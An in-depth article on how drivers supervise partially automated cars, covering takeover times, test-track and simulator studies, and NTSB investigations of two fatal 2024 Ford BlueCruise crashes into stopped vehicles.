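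Pipkorn and colleagues think the likely reason is expectation. Adaptive cruise control cannot steer round anything, so its users have no reason to wait for it to try. Losing the physical task may also matter, because people's eyes continuously guide their hands when they steer, and automatic steering breaks this link. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an experiment by Navarro and colleagues in which drivers who took over from automatic steering had less time to spare before reaching an obstacle and strayed farther sideways than manual drivers. Either explanation would explain why the hands-on-wheel rule failed, because drivers who rest a hand on a wheel that turns by itself aren't steering.

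Car designers could keep drivers involved by making the assistance less complete. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that less precise lane keeping would lead drivers to steer more often and trust the system less. But a system that drifts in its lane introduces its own errors, and drivers who distrust it may switch it off. Victor and colleagues see two acceptable designs: a car that does not rely on the driver at all, or one that makes it unmistakable that the driver is in charge and must take an active part.

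### What the 55 successful drivers achieved

Without supervisors, all 76 cars would have hit the obstacle. The supervisors prevented 55 of those crashes (72%), with no warning and after half an hour with little to do. Forty-nine of them did it by steering alone. All had a hand on the wheel and had started steering by the last second.

This result is hard to reconcile with *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, a simulator study in which partial automation malfunctioned at a bend. It concludes that drivers are generally unsuitable as monitors if they have to recognise the danger by themselves, yet most drivers on the Volvo track did recognise it. But a parked car is visible long before the driver has to react, whereas a driver approaching a bend sees nothing wrong until the car fails to turn.

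Whether a 72% success rate is good enough depends on how many hazards the car handles by itself. Suppose it handles a share *q* of such obstacles and its supervisor misses 28% of the rest. If a person who steers for themselves would hit a share *m* of all these obstacles, the supervised car is safer when

q > 1 − m/0.28

| Share that a driver who steers would hit | Share that the car must handle by itself |
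|---|---|
| 1% | more than 96% |
| 5% | more than 82% |
| 22% | more than 21% |

The last row uses the upper limit for the 15 drivers with adaptive cruise control. Fifteen drivers are too few to set the standard that automation has to meet. The calculation also assumes that the miss rate stays at 28%, although it would probably rise as the car improved.

The test track could have biased the miss rate in either direction. The drivers knew they were in a study and had two other people in the car, so some may have assumed that the researchers would not let them crash. But they had also received instructions earlier that day, were being watched, and had used the system for only half an hour, all of which may have kept them more alert. The road was also empty, so a driver could swerve into the next lane without checking for oncoming traffic. Pipkorn (2022), in *The driver response process in assisted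 and automated driving*, argues that a real car on a track is still more realistic than a simulator, where people may take greater risks because they know they can't be hurt. The drivers who used adaptive cruise control faced much the same artificial conditions and all avoided the obstacle, so the setting alone is unlikely to have caused the crashes.

### Accurate and misleading training

The Volvo researchers gave everyone accurate information, so they could not measure the effect of a false impression. Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tested this at Virginia Tech with 96 drivers. They modified an Infiniti Q50 so that its steering assistance could work at high or low capability. In half of the combinations of capability and training, the training matched what the system could do. In the other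 half, it overstated or understated the system's capability.

Participants drove first on public roads and then on a test track. In 12 trials on the track, the researchers asked them to send text messages, watch a video or simply drive. In the seventh trial, either the steering assistance failed and the car left its lane, or a vehicle ahead moved aside to reveal a slow vehicle.

Drivers who were told in training that the system was capable were more likely to take their hands off the wheel on public roads, regardless of its actual capability. They were also more likely to have their hands off just before the surprise event. But neither the training nor the system's capability had a detectable effect on response times. Several drivers, including some from each training group, did not brake for the slow vehicle and relied on the adaptive cruise control to respond.

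The lack of a training effect on response time fits the Volvo finding that hands on the wheel did not lead to earlier steering, but it is weaker evidence that training does not matter. If half of the participants met each event, each event involved 24 drivers with each kind of training. Assuming that response times had a standard deviation of 0.5 s, the experiment would reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 s or more. On the Volvo track, a delay shorter than this could turn a near miss into a collision.

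Experience changed behaviour more clearly than instruction did. After the surprise, drivers in every group were more likely to have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, and they paid less attention to the texts and videos. The researchers could follow this improvement only for the remaining five trials. Drivers of a reliable car seldom have such a surprise, and its effect may fade between failures.

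Drivers' stated trust remained high after the surprise, with no significant change, although they were now watching more carefully. People can evidently supervise better without reporting less trust, which is another reason for caution about the Volvo ratings. It also suggests that a car should assess its driver's readiness from behaviour rather than stated opinions.

### Drivers who own such cars

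Owners have months or years to learn what their car can do, and in that time they may see enough failures to understand its limits or have enough uneventful journeys to forget them. In *I use it too liberally*, Nordhoff and Hagenzieker studied drivers' reflections on using partial automation. They describe misuse as a known problem on public roads and link it to trust that does not match the system's real abilities. Some users in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* admitted they had stopped paying attention until the car switched the assistance off.

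These accounts describe drivers' habits but can't show how often drivers fail to intervene when they need to. The takeovers that Wang and Zhou recorded in owners' cars on real roads show how drivers behave when they intervene, but the data omit cases in which the driver waited for the car to act. To compare owners with the Volvo participants, researchers would need to find every time the automation failed to respond to a hazard, including times when the driver did nothing and the car hit something or narrowly missed it.

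## Takeovers: how much time drivers need to resume control

The Volvo drivers had to work out that the car was not going to act. At Level 3, the car normally issues a takeover request when the driver needs to act. Researchers measure takeover time from that request, or from the event that calls for a takeover, to the driver's first deliberate control input. In many experiments, steering counts as deliberate once the wheel has turned by 2 degrees, and braking once the pedal is 10% of the way down.

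### Average takeover times

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, nearly all of them in simulators. The studies gave 520 average takeover times for different conditions, with an overall mean of 2.72 s. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 s, partly because the tasks had little in common. In one study, people braked for a conspicuous red stop sign after 0.87 s on average. In the study with the slowest takeovers, the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

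Comparisons within a single study are more informative, because the other conditions stay the same. Zhang and colleagues averaged these differences.

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| long instead of short time budget | +1.35 s |
| holding a device such as a phone | +1.33 s |
| eyes closed instead of alert | +1.19 s |
| visual task without a device in the hand | +0.29 s |
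| second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s |
| audible instead of purely visual request | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes and audible requests come from five or fewer studies each. Handheld devices delay drivers much more than screens mounted in the car, which suggests that much of the delay is physical. In another experiment by Zhang's team, drivers needed more time to move their arms back to the controls than to perceive and understand the request.

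Of the 129 studies, 92 tested the same people under several conditions, which gave them practice. The average takeover times in these studies may therefore be shorter than an owner would need for a first takeover, or for one after months without any. Rydström, Mullaart and colleagues also concluded that drivers need repeated takeovers before they can resume control easily, based on a study on real roads (*Drivers' Performance in Non-critical Take-Overs From an Automated Driving System*).

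Age had no consistent effect, although some studies compared groups whose average ages were about 20 and 70. An experiment by Körber and colleagues (2016), tabulated in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, tested younger and older drivers at three traffic densities, with and without a phone conversation. Across the six combinations, the older drivers took an average of 3.11 s to take over and the younger ones 3.26 s. Within each group, times had a standard deviation of 0.9 to 1.4 s, many times the difference between the groups. A designer could therefore predict very little about a driver's takeover time from age alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by taking over promptly even when they could wait, or by getting less involved in other tasks.

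Studies disagree on whether traffic lengthens takeovers. In Körber's experiment, the younger drivers without a phone took 2.58 s in light traffic and 3.52 s in dense traffic, and Zhang and colleagues also found that surrounding traffic lengthened takeovers. But in a 2025 meta-analysis of 51 studies, summarised by NRSO, a road-safety observatory in Athens, Marios Sekadakis and George Yannis found shorter takeover times in heavier traffic, possibly because it makes drivers more attentive. Both effects could be real, because traffic gives drivers more to check before they act but also more reason to watch the road beforehand.

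### How drivers use extra time

Drivers tend to take longer to resume control when they have more time to do so. An earlier review, cited by Zhang and colleagues, reported mean takeover times of 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 s for time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 s. Drivers used between 38% and 51% of the available time on average, which resembles the evidence-accumulation model, where a driver uses a fixed fraction of the time budget. Takeover times do not keep rising indefinitely, however. When Wu and colleagues (2024) tested budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 s, mean times rose from 2.07 to 2.98 and 3.47 s, then fell to 3.08 s.

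Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, put drivers under no time pressure. Their 26 drivers either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and resumed control when the car prompted them. The drivers were aged 20 to 52 and were travelling at a simulated 70 mph in normal motorway conditions (University of Southampton, *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). They took between 1.9 and 25.7 s to resume control. Drivers with the newspaper were slower on average and varied more.

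Like the braking times for the distant parked car, these times partly reflect when drivers chose to act rather than how quickly they could have acted. A driver who took 25.7 s to take over would therefore not necessarily crash in an emergency. But some people respond this slowly when they see no need to hurry, which matters if the car's estimate of the remaining time is wrong.

Eriksson warns against using time budgets from emergency experiments for routine takeovers. A driver given only seven seconds to take over at the end of a motorway section might brake harshly or swerve by accident. That may be acceptable if it avoids a crash, but in a routine takeover it endangers other road users.

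### The slowest takeovers

A time budget has to cover the slow takeovers as well as the average one. Suppose that takeover times have a mean of 3 s and a standard deviation of 1.5 s. If they followed a normal curve, which is symmetrical, about 0.4% of them would exceed 7 s. Real takeover times are not symmetrical, because nobody can respond in less than no time but some people take very long. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the time follows a normal curve, has a similar long tail. For a mean *M* and a standard deviation *S*, its parameters are

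σ² = ln(1 + S²/M²)

μ = ln M − σ²/2

and the share of takeovers that last longer than a budget *B* is

P(T > B) = 1 − Φ((ln B − μ)/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the example, σ is 0.47 and μ is 0.99, so a 7 s budget lies 2.03 standard deviations above the middle of the curve. About 2% of takeovers take longer.

| Time budget | Later than this, normal curve | Later than this, lognormal curve |
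|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 9.1% | 9.4% |
| 7 s | 0.4% | 2.1% |
| 10 s | 1 in 650,000 | 1 in 370 |

The two curves give similar estimates at 5 s, but at 10 s the estimates differ by a factor of more than a thousand. An experiment with 30 participants can't show which curve is right at 10 s, because it would usually contain no takeover that long. The lognormal curve is also an assumption. Zhang and colleagues found that it fits the average times from different studies better than a normal curve does, but the distribution of individual drivers' times could have an even longer tail.

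The mean also doesn't show how much takeover times vary. With a mean of 3 s, 0.3% of takeovers take longer than 7 s if the standard deviation is 1 s, and 4.5% do if it is 2 s. Across the studies, the mean and standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82, so conditions that slow the average driver also tend to make drivers' times vary more. In Zhang and colleagues' statistical model, holding a device multiplies the mean time by 1.26. If it lengthens every takeover in the example by that factor, the mean rises from 3 to 3.8 s and the share of takeovers longer than 7 s roughly triples, from 2.1% to 6.2%.

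Published averages can also leave out the slowest drivers. If a participant never responded before the simulated crash, the study usually had no takeover time to include. Dropping every takeover beyond 7 s from the example lowers the mean only from 3.0 to 2.9 s, but it cuts the standard deviation from 1.5 to 1.26 s. A lognormal curve fitted to the remaining data would put 1% of takeovers beyond 7 s, half the true share.

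People who do not respond at all set a floor that no budget can lower. If a share p₀ of requests gets no response, for example because the driver is asleep, the total share of late or missing takeovers is

p₀ + (1 − p₀)·P(T > B)

With p₀ at 1%, an invented figure, this comes to 3.1% for a 7 s budget, 1.3% for 10 s and 1.0% for 15 s. Beyond a certain point, extra warning time helps little, so the car has to be able to stop safely by itself.

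For these reasons, Zhang and colleagues say that their meta-analysis cannot establish what time budget is safe. As with missed failures, the averages don't show whether the same people are late each time. If every driver had a 2.1% chance of exceeding 7 s on each request, about 19% of drivers would do so at least once in ten requests, compared with 2.1% if the same drivers were late every time. The many experiments with repeated takeovers could help distinguish these cases, but researchers published only averages for most of them. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to release the time of each takeover.

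### Choosing a time budget

Researchers now usually give drivers seven seconds to resume control. On the road, Mercedes-Benz gives them ten, according to Liang (2026), in *Adaptive Takeover Time Budgets in Conditionally Automated Driving*, and some regulations set a legal minimum. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* tabulates experiments whose recommended times range from 5 to 15 seconds. The recommendations differ partly because the experiments tested different situations and had different aims, such as avoiding collisions, keeping traffic efficient or making drivers comfortable.

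The budget has to be longer than the takeover time, because a driver who has just touched the wheel still has to steer or brake. The review calls the extra time the takeover buffer:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer

In the tabulated experiments, drivers took 2.65 s on average to take over, and the recommended time budgets left an average buffer of 6.0 s after that. Slower drivers would have a smaller buffer. With the resulting budget of 8.65 s, a driver who needs 7 s to take over has only 1.65 s left.

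Li and colleagues (2021) compared buffers of 3, 4, 5 and 6 s in one set of conditions and found that 4 s was the shortest that met their collision target. Applying that requirement to the lognormal example is a stricter test than checking whether drivers respond before the deadline.

| Time budget | Takeovers that begin in time | Takeovers that leave at least 4 s |
|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 97.9% | 59% |
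| 10 s | 99.7% | 96% |
| 15 s | over 99.9% | 99.9% |

By this measure, the time budget typically used in research is long enough for only slightly more than half of takeovers. The comparison is rough because drivers given more time would also take longer to respond, and drivers need less of a buffer to stay in their lane than to change lanes.

If the time budget is very long, drivers may get the request well before anything looks wrong, take it for a false alarm and ignore it. The right time budget also depends on speed. Tanshi and Söffker (2022) found that seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h.

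Liang therefore proposes adaptive time budgets, in which the car predicts how long the driver will take each time and adds a buffer. According to the review she co-wrote, signals of physical readiness, such as data from sensors in the wheel and pedals, are widely validated predictors. A fixed profile of the driver, such as age or past records, adapts poorly to momentary changes because it captures only between-driver variation. Sensors can also track within-driver variation.

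Suppose a car has to ensure that only one takeover in 1,000 starts late. In the lognormal example, a single time budget for all drivers would have to be 11.6 s, before any buffer. If sensors could predict half of the variance in the logarithm of takeover time, a typical driver would need 7.5 s. A driver predicted to be slower than typical by one standard deviation of the predictions would need 10.5 s, and one predicted to be faster by the same margin would need 5.4 s. Most drivers would therefore get a shorter warning than under the single budget, while slow drivers would get one almost as long.

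This works only if sensors or a map identify the problem at least 10.5 s ahead, which is about 380 m at 130 km/h. Liang limits her proposal to foreseeable takeovers, such as the end of an automated section or the start of roadworks. She considers an automatic fallback necessary for sudden obstacles, because they leave no extra time for a slow driver.

### When a quick takeover is a poor one

A driver who takes over quickly has more time for the manoeuvre. Under the swerving formula used for the Volvo drivers, someone with a 7 s time budget who takes over after 2 s can move 3.5 m into the next lane with a lateral acceleration of less than 0.3 m/s². Someone who takes over after 5.5 s needs 3.1 m/s², which is a sharp swerve.

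Across the studies that Sekadakis and Yannis reviewed, shorter takeover times were associated with stronger braking and steering, more variable lane position and a moderate increase in crashes. Urgent situations make drivers act fast and also leave them little room, so a short takeover time can be a sign of danger rather than its cause, and the finding does not mean that drivers should respond more slowly. Comparing fast and slow drivers in the same situation would separate these two explanations, which an average over different situations mixes together.

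Drivers may also take over quickly without looking first. Takeover time ends at the driver's first input, whether or not the driver has checked the mirrors or understood why the car requested a takeover. Zhang and colleagues describe experiments in which drivers under high mental workload or with a short time budget responded quickly but braked or steered hazardously. A driver who steered into an occupied lane after 2 s and crashed would have a better takeover time than one who checked the mirror and steered into a gap after 3.5 s. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise against designing for a low average takeover time. They prefer sensors with a longer range, so that drivers have enough time.

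### Takeovers that nobody requests

At Level 2, drivers often take over without any request, so no signal marks when they should have acted. Wang and Zhou instead timed everything from the moment the assistance switched off. Their dataset, ADAS-TO, contains 16,446 clips of 20 seconds each, from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models. Most show drivers doing something planned: 4,192 turns, 3,090 stops at lights or signs and 2,581 lane changes. After removing these and the unclear cases, they kept 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was keeping to a lane or following another car.

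In 65.6% of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver's input began before the assistance switched off. The median interval between the two was 0.08 s. Pressing the brake commonly switches the assistance off, so the order often results from the car's design, and it does not show how early the driver noticed the problem.

In 78.5% of the takeovers where the car was still closing on the one ahead, the time to collision fell further after the assistance switched off. Averaged over all takeovers with braking, it reached its lowest point about 1.2 s after the switch. Wang and Zhou estimate that half of the closing conflicts had eased after 2.1 s, either because the car stopped closing or because the time to collision returned to its earlier level. About a quarter had not eased after five seconds.

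A falling time to collision does not by itself mean that the driver is braking too gently. If *s* is the gap, *c* the closing speed and *b* how much harder the driver brakes than the car ahead, the time to collision changes at the rate

d(s/c)/dt = −1 + s·b/c²

The time to collision starts to rise only when *b* exceeds c²/s, but half of that is enough to avoid a collision. For example, if a car is 40 m behind another and closing at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 4 s. If the driver then brakes 1.5 m/s² harder than the car ahead, the time to collision keeps falling for 3.7 s, to 3.0 s, yet the cars never get closer than about 7 m. Many of the 78.5% may have been controlled responses of this kind. The recordings also don't show what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

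Other takeovers appear to leave smaller safety margins. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 clips they had selected for signs of danger, such as hard braking or a small safety margin. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle in its path, and in 40% of these the time to collision fell below 2 s after the takeover. In 97 of the 323, the vehicle ahead was visible on video but was missing, late or wrong in the car's recorded signals. The recordings are not enough to determine which component was at fault, or even whether the manufacturer's own system had missed the vehicle. But in events like these, a supervising driver may have had to correct the automation.

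Because ADAS-TO leaves out drivers who never intervened, it cannot show how often drivers miss failures. If 100 cars failed to brake, it could record only the cases in which the driver took over, and the clips would look equally successful whether there were 72 of them or 50. Wang and Zhou also sampled over a thousand episodes in which the car closed in on another car and the driver left the assistance on. Those could include missed failures, but nobody judged whether the driver should have acted.

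### Different thresholds for intervening

Without a takeover request, each driver decides what counts as a reason to intervene. Some of the Tesla users in the interviews quoted earlier switched the automation off because they expected it to fail, such as in bad weather. Others did so after it steered erratically, or because a passenger was uncomfortable. Two drivers who react equally fast can therefore take over at very different moments.

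Suppose a car approaches a queue of stopped traffic at 72 km/h. A working automated system would start braking gently 80 m away. Four drivers would each wait until a different point before intervening.

| Driver intervenes at | If the system works | If the system fails, time left to start braking at 7 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | unneeded takeover | 8.6 s |
| 100 m | unneeded takeover | 3.6 s |
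| 50 m | no takeover | 1.1 s |
| 30 m | no takeover | less than 0.1 s |

When the system works, the two trusting drivers have no recorded takeovers and seem to be using it well, while the other two interrupt the car every time. The trusting drivers' risk becomes visible only when the system fails. The third driver then has about a second to move a foot to the brake, and the last has already waited too long. A driver who intervenes at 100 m never finds out that the car would have braked, so experience may do as little to correct an overcautious threshold as a reliable car does to correct a trusting one.

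Some failures leave no time to be cautious, such as the malfunction at a bend in the simulator study mentioned earlier. A car that goes straight on at speed *v* in a bend of radius *R* has left its path after *t* seconds by about

y = v²t²/(2R)

A car that goes straight on in a bend with a 400 m radius at 72 km/h is 0.5 m off its path after one second. If it starts in the middle of its lane with 0.9 m to spare on either side, it crosses the line after 1.3 s. Suppose one driver reacts when the car is 20 cm off its path, while another, who is used to a car that wanders a little, reacts only at 50 cm. Both need another half-second to start turning the wheel. The first driver therefore starts steering after 1.1 s, while the car is still in its lane, and the second after 1.5 s, when it is over the line.

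Wang and Zhou looked for a common trigger for takeovers in ordinary traffic. They fitted a model of how drivers brake after a takeover, then used it to simulate the second before the takeover. Drivers were more likely to take over when looming, the rate at which the gap closes relative to its size, was higher than in the simulation. For each extra 0.01 per second of looming, the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second rose by about 20%. That is the difference between a time to collision of 10 s and one of 9.1 s.

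The comparison with human braking improves predictions of takeovers slightly. Given a quarter-second that ended in a takeover and one that did not, a model using closing speed and other measures ranked them correctly 75.6% of the time. Adding the comparison raised this to 76.5%. Accuracy could be limited because drivers differ in how small a gap alarms them, or because the sensors missed some of their reasons to intervene.

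Researchers could in principle use ADAS-TO to tell these explanations apart, because it has an average of 45 clips per driver, far more than any experiment with surprises. But Wang and Zhou have not reported how much drivers' thresholds differ. They tested their models on drivers whose data they had not used to fit them. A common rule worked reasonably well, but this test doesn't show how much better a rule fitted to each driver would do. The clips are also unevenly spread among drivers. In the main analysis of what precedes a takeover, five of the 182 drivers supplied 75 of the 308 takeovers (24%), although the link with looming remained when Wang and Zhou left those five out.

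A driver-level analysis would also have to separate the driver from the car. Someone whose car usually brakes late will take over at shorter distances than someone whose car brakes early, even if both have the same threshold for intervening. The fairest comparison would be between owners of the same model with the same software, each followed through many approaches to slower traffic. If some of them consistently intervened later than others, a carmaker could warn those drivers earlier. If each owner's threshold varied from day to day, the car would have to assess the driver's readiness on each approach.

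## The Ford BlueCruise crashes: drivers who avoided a stopped car and drivers who hit it

Recordings of takeovers leave out drivers who never take over. Crash investigations include them, but usually only when the outcome was serious. In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free partial automation, hit stationary cars at motorway speed. The crashes happened about a week apart and killed three people. Neither Ford driver braked or steered, but at both places another driver had just steered around the same obstacle.

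The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated both crashes. Each Ford recorded the direction of its driver's gaze five times a second for the five seconds before it crashed, so more is known about the drivers who crashed than about those who avoided the stopped cars.

### San Antonio: 12 seconds of clear view

On the evening of 24 February, a Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. The road was straight, dry and lit, and traffic was sparse. Approaching drivers could see the Honda from about 400 m away, or about 12 s before reaching it at 75 mph. Some of its rear lights were probably on. Investigators could not determine why it had stopped. Its driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit.

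A woman in a Chevrolet Cruze came up behind the Honda at 65 to 70 mph, by her estimate. Her car had no cruise control. She narrowly avoided the Honda by changing lanes more quickly than usual, though she said she did not jerk the car. She then saw in her mirror another car hit the Honda, 5 to 15 s later by her varying estimates.

That car, the Ford, was travelling at 74.7 mph. Its 44-year-old driver had bought it new and driven it nearly 12,000 miles. He was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. The car had alerted him to look at the road 29 seconds before the crash and again 8 seconds before it. He looked up three times in the last five seconds.

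| Look at the road | Length | Distance to the Honda when it began | Escape still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.4 s | 120 m | stopping, if he braked within 1.2 s |
| Second | 0.4 s | 53 m | a sharp swerve, if he steered within 0.6 s |
| Third | 0.2 s | 7 m | none |

The last column assumes hard braking at 7 m/s² and a 2 m swerve at 4 m/s², as in the earlier examples. The NTSB says in one passage that he looked ahead for no more than 0.4 s in total, but the separate looks add up to 1.0 s.

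Looming had already passed 0.2 per second when the Ford driver first looked at the road. In the recordings of real emergencies, drivers who looked back that late braked after 0.42 s on average. The Ford driver's looks lasted no longer than that, so he was turning back to the screen about when a typical driver would have started braking. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

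People differ in how quickly they can detect hazards. The NTSB cites an experiment in which half of the road scenes contained a hazard. Younger participants needed about 0.25 s to detect hazards with 80% accuracy, while older ones needed about 0.45 s. A look of 0.4 s would be long enough for some people and slightly too short for others. But in another experiment, only 1% of scenes contained a hazard, and participants given a brief look missed 57% of sudden, obvious hazards. A quiet motorway at night is more like the second experiment, so quick perception might not have helped the driver much.

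### Philadelphia: a drunk driver at 72 mph in a 45 mph zone

At 3:16 a.m. on 3 March, a broken-down Toyota Prius was in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The road curved right over a gentle crest, so the stopped cars were visible from at least 160 m when no traffic was in the way. Roadworks had reduced the speed limit to 45 mph.

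The Hyundai Genesis driver mentioned earlier was ahead of the Ford. She swerved clear but hit the barriers, and was unhurt. Moments later the Ford struck the Elantra at 72.4 mph and pushed it into the Prius and then into a passing Toyota Corolla. The drivers of the Elantra and the Prius were getting out or already standing in the road, and both died.

The Ford driver was 23. The NTSB estimated from a hospital blood test that her blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL at the time of the crash, about twice Pennsylvania's limit of 0.08. She had also used cannabis, though investigators could not tell how recently. The car recorded her gaze as on the windscreen throughout the last five seconds before the crash. However, an image from two seconds before the crash shows her left hand around a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. She was not on a call or texting,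 according to the phone company's records, but investigators never obtained the phone and could not rule out that she was using other apps.

It is unclear how long she could have seen the Elantra. The Ford's recording of traffic ahead starts only two seconds before the crash. By then the Genesis was already in the centre lane, just beyond the stopped cars, so the recording does not show how long it had been hiding them. The next table gives the time a driver would have had before needing to brake at 7 m/s² to stop short of the Elantra, both with a clear view throughout and with a view that opened only at 64 m, the Ford's distance two seconds before the crash.

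| Speed | View clear from 160 m | View opens at 64 m |
|---|---|---|
| 45 mph | 6.5 s | 1.7 s |
| 65 mph | 3.4 s | 0.1 s |
| 71 mph | 2.8 s | cannot stop |

If the Genesis hid the Elantra until the last two seconds, a sober, attentive driver going 71 mph who braked after one second would still have hit it at about 53 mph. That driver could have tried to swerve, but the Corolla was passing in the next lane. The NTSB concludes that an attentive driver at the speed limit would probably have had time to notice the hazard and at least begin to avoid it, but this is much less certain at the Ford's speed.

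### What a comparison of the four drivers can show

| | Cruze | Ford, San Antonio | Genesis | Ford, Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | changed lanes safely | hit the Honda | swerved clear, then hit barriers | hit the Elantra |
| Speed | 65–70 mph (own estimate) | 75 mph | unknown before the swerve | 71–72 mph |
| Speed limit | 70 mph | 70 mph | 45 mph | 45 mph |
| Attention | noticed the Honda | mostly on the central screen | noticed the cars; no sign of distraction in the police report | probably on a phone |
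| Alcohol | not reported | no signs found | no sign in the police report | 0.14–0.19 g/dL |
| Automation | none | hands-free | not reported | hands-free |
| Sight distance | about 400 m | about 400 m | at least 160 m in clear traffic | at least 160 m, reduced by the Genesis |

This is not a controlled comparison. The Ford driver in Philadelphia combined alcohol, speed and a phone, any of which could have caused a crash without automation. The two drivers in San Antonio are more alike, but people also look at navigation screens when they drive ordinary cars. Nobody recorded where the Cruze and Genesis drivers were looking. The selection is also uneven because the investigators started from fatal crashes. Other drivers, some perhaps supervising automation, may have passed the stopped cars earlier without being recorded.

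The comparison shows that avoiding the Honda was possible. The Cruze driver did it at a similar speed on the same stretch of road, and she did not recall seeing any lights on the Honda. One case is not enough to tell what share of attentive drivers would have done the same. The Genesis is weaker evidence because its driver avoided one collision but then had another, and may have been travelling much more slowly than the Ford.

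One night also cannot show whether the Ford drivers were consistently worse than the others. The known causes were mostly temporary: drinking, phone use, and an unfamiliar route to a charger. Neither driver had a moving violation on record, so an employer who screened supervisors by their driving records would have accepted both. Either driver may still have driven this way habitually.

### Why the cars did not stop by themselves

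BlueCruise normally slows down for a vehicle ahead, but Ford designed its speed control not to slow for stationary vehicles when the car is traveling above 65 mph. Stationary vehicles are those the sensors have never registered as moving. The hands-free mode works at up to 80 mph. Both Fords were traveling between 65 and 80 mph, so BlueCruise could steer without the driver's hands on the wheel, but its speed control would not slow for a stationary vehicle.

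The owner's manual has general warnings but does not mention this limit. Experience could also mislead an owner. Ford's definition of "stationary" excludes cars that come to a halt while the sensors are tracking them, so someone who has often seen BlueCruise stop behind slowing traffic may expect it to stop for a parked car too. As on the Volvo test track, a driver can watch the road and still wrongly predict what the car will do.

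Ford set the limit to avoid false alarms. Radar also detects signs, bridges and overpasses, and a car that brakes hard for a bridge may be hit from behind. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that one in 10,000 stationary objects detected at high speed is a car in the lane. A system that recognises 99% of those cars and mistakes 0.1% of the other objects for cars would still brake unnecessarily about ten times for every car in the lane.

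Automatic emergency braking, a separate system that acts when a collision is close, was switched on in both cars but did not brake in either. It brakes only when the combined camera and radar signals reach the highest confidence level, 5 on a scale from 0 to 5. In Philadelphia, the car registered the stationary Elantra only 0.4 s before impact, 15 m away, with a confidence of 0. Full braking at that point would have reduced the impact speed by at most about 11 mph. If the driver got a collision warning at all, it came in the last 0.2 s. In San Antonio, the module that would have stored such details failed to record the crash.

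Ford told the NTSB that it would not expect the current generation of such systems to respond to a stationary car in conditions like these. Established tests did not cover these conditions either. When Ford made these cars, the two main American test programmes checked emergency braking for a stopped car at no more than 25 mph, and the European one at up to about 50 mph. The Mach-E did well in all three. A new federal standard, which applies to most new vehicles from September 2029, requires emergency braking to avoid a stationary car at up to 62 mph and to activate at up to about 90 mph, but it sets no minimum speed reduction above 62 mph. The NTSB estimated that a car travelling at 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph if it started braking at the distance needed to pass the 62 mph test.

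It is tempting to treat the speed control, the emergency braking and the driver as three independent safeguards. If each missed one stopped car in ten, all three would then miss one in a thousand. But the same conditions can defeat several of them at once:

share of stopped cars hit = P(speed control fails) × P(braking fails, given that) × P(driver fails, given both)

At 75 mph the first factor is 100% by design. If the second is 90% at night and the driver still misses one in ten, the car hits nine of every hundred stopped cars, 90 times as many as the independent calculation predicts. These figures are also invented, and they probably understate how often the driver misses a stopped car, because drivers have less reason to watch the road if the car seems to have two other safeguards.

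### A driver monitoring system that a glance could reset

A driver monitoring system uses sensors to check whether the driver is paying attention and gives warnings when they aren't. In the Mach-E, a camera on the steering column tracks the driver's eyes and head. The car alerts a driver who looks away for five continuous seconds. If the driver keeps looking away, the alerts become more urgent, and the car eventually slows to walking pace or stops.

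Looking at the road for at least 0.2 s reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 s, glance up for 0.2 s and repeat, spending 96% of the time looking away without getting an alert. At the speed of the San Antonio Ford, the car would travel 160 m each time the driver looked away.

The driver in San Antonio did not go to this extreme, but he looked at the screen for four of the last five seconds, and the system classified him as attentive throughout. The NTSB estimates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, including the long glances that triggered the two alerts. Euro NCAP, the European safety-rating programme, expects monitoring systems to detect when a driver's glances away from the road add up to ten seconds within such a 30-second period, and to restart the count only after the driver has looked at the road for two seconds.

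A better count might not have saved him, though, because he had already received two alerts, the second only eight seconds before the crash, and soon looked away again after each. The reminders on the Volvo track had the same weakness. An extra warning would help a driver who had lost track of time more than one who had decided to put off looking at the road.

In Philadelphia the problem was where the driver was looking rather than when. The camera points up at the driver's face from behind the wheel, and its view does not include the space between the top of the wheel and the windscreen. Investigators seated a volunteer in another Mach-E in the same position and had him look at a phone held at the top of the wheel. Whether he held it upright or sideways, the system consistently recorded that he was looking at the windscreen. It had rated the real driver as attentive with high confidence.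 Ford had not designed the system to detect impairment, so it would also have rated a drunk driver without a phone as attentive if he stared ahead.

The system did detect one lapse and alerted her 26 s before the crash. The NTSB suspects that she then held the phone at the top of the wheel to avoid triggering another alert. The recording cannot confirm her intention, because that is also a convenient place to hold a phone.

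### Overreliance and Ford's reply

Overreliance means trusting an automated system to handle situations that it cannot. The NTSB found that distraction stemming from overreliance was part of the probable cause of both the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes. In Philadelphia, impairment was also part of the probable cause, and excessive speed and Ford's failure to integrate its speed-limit system properly with BlueCruise contributed to the crash.

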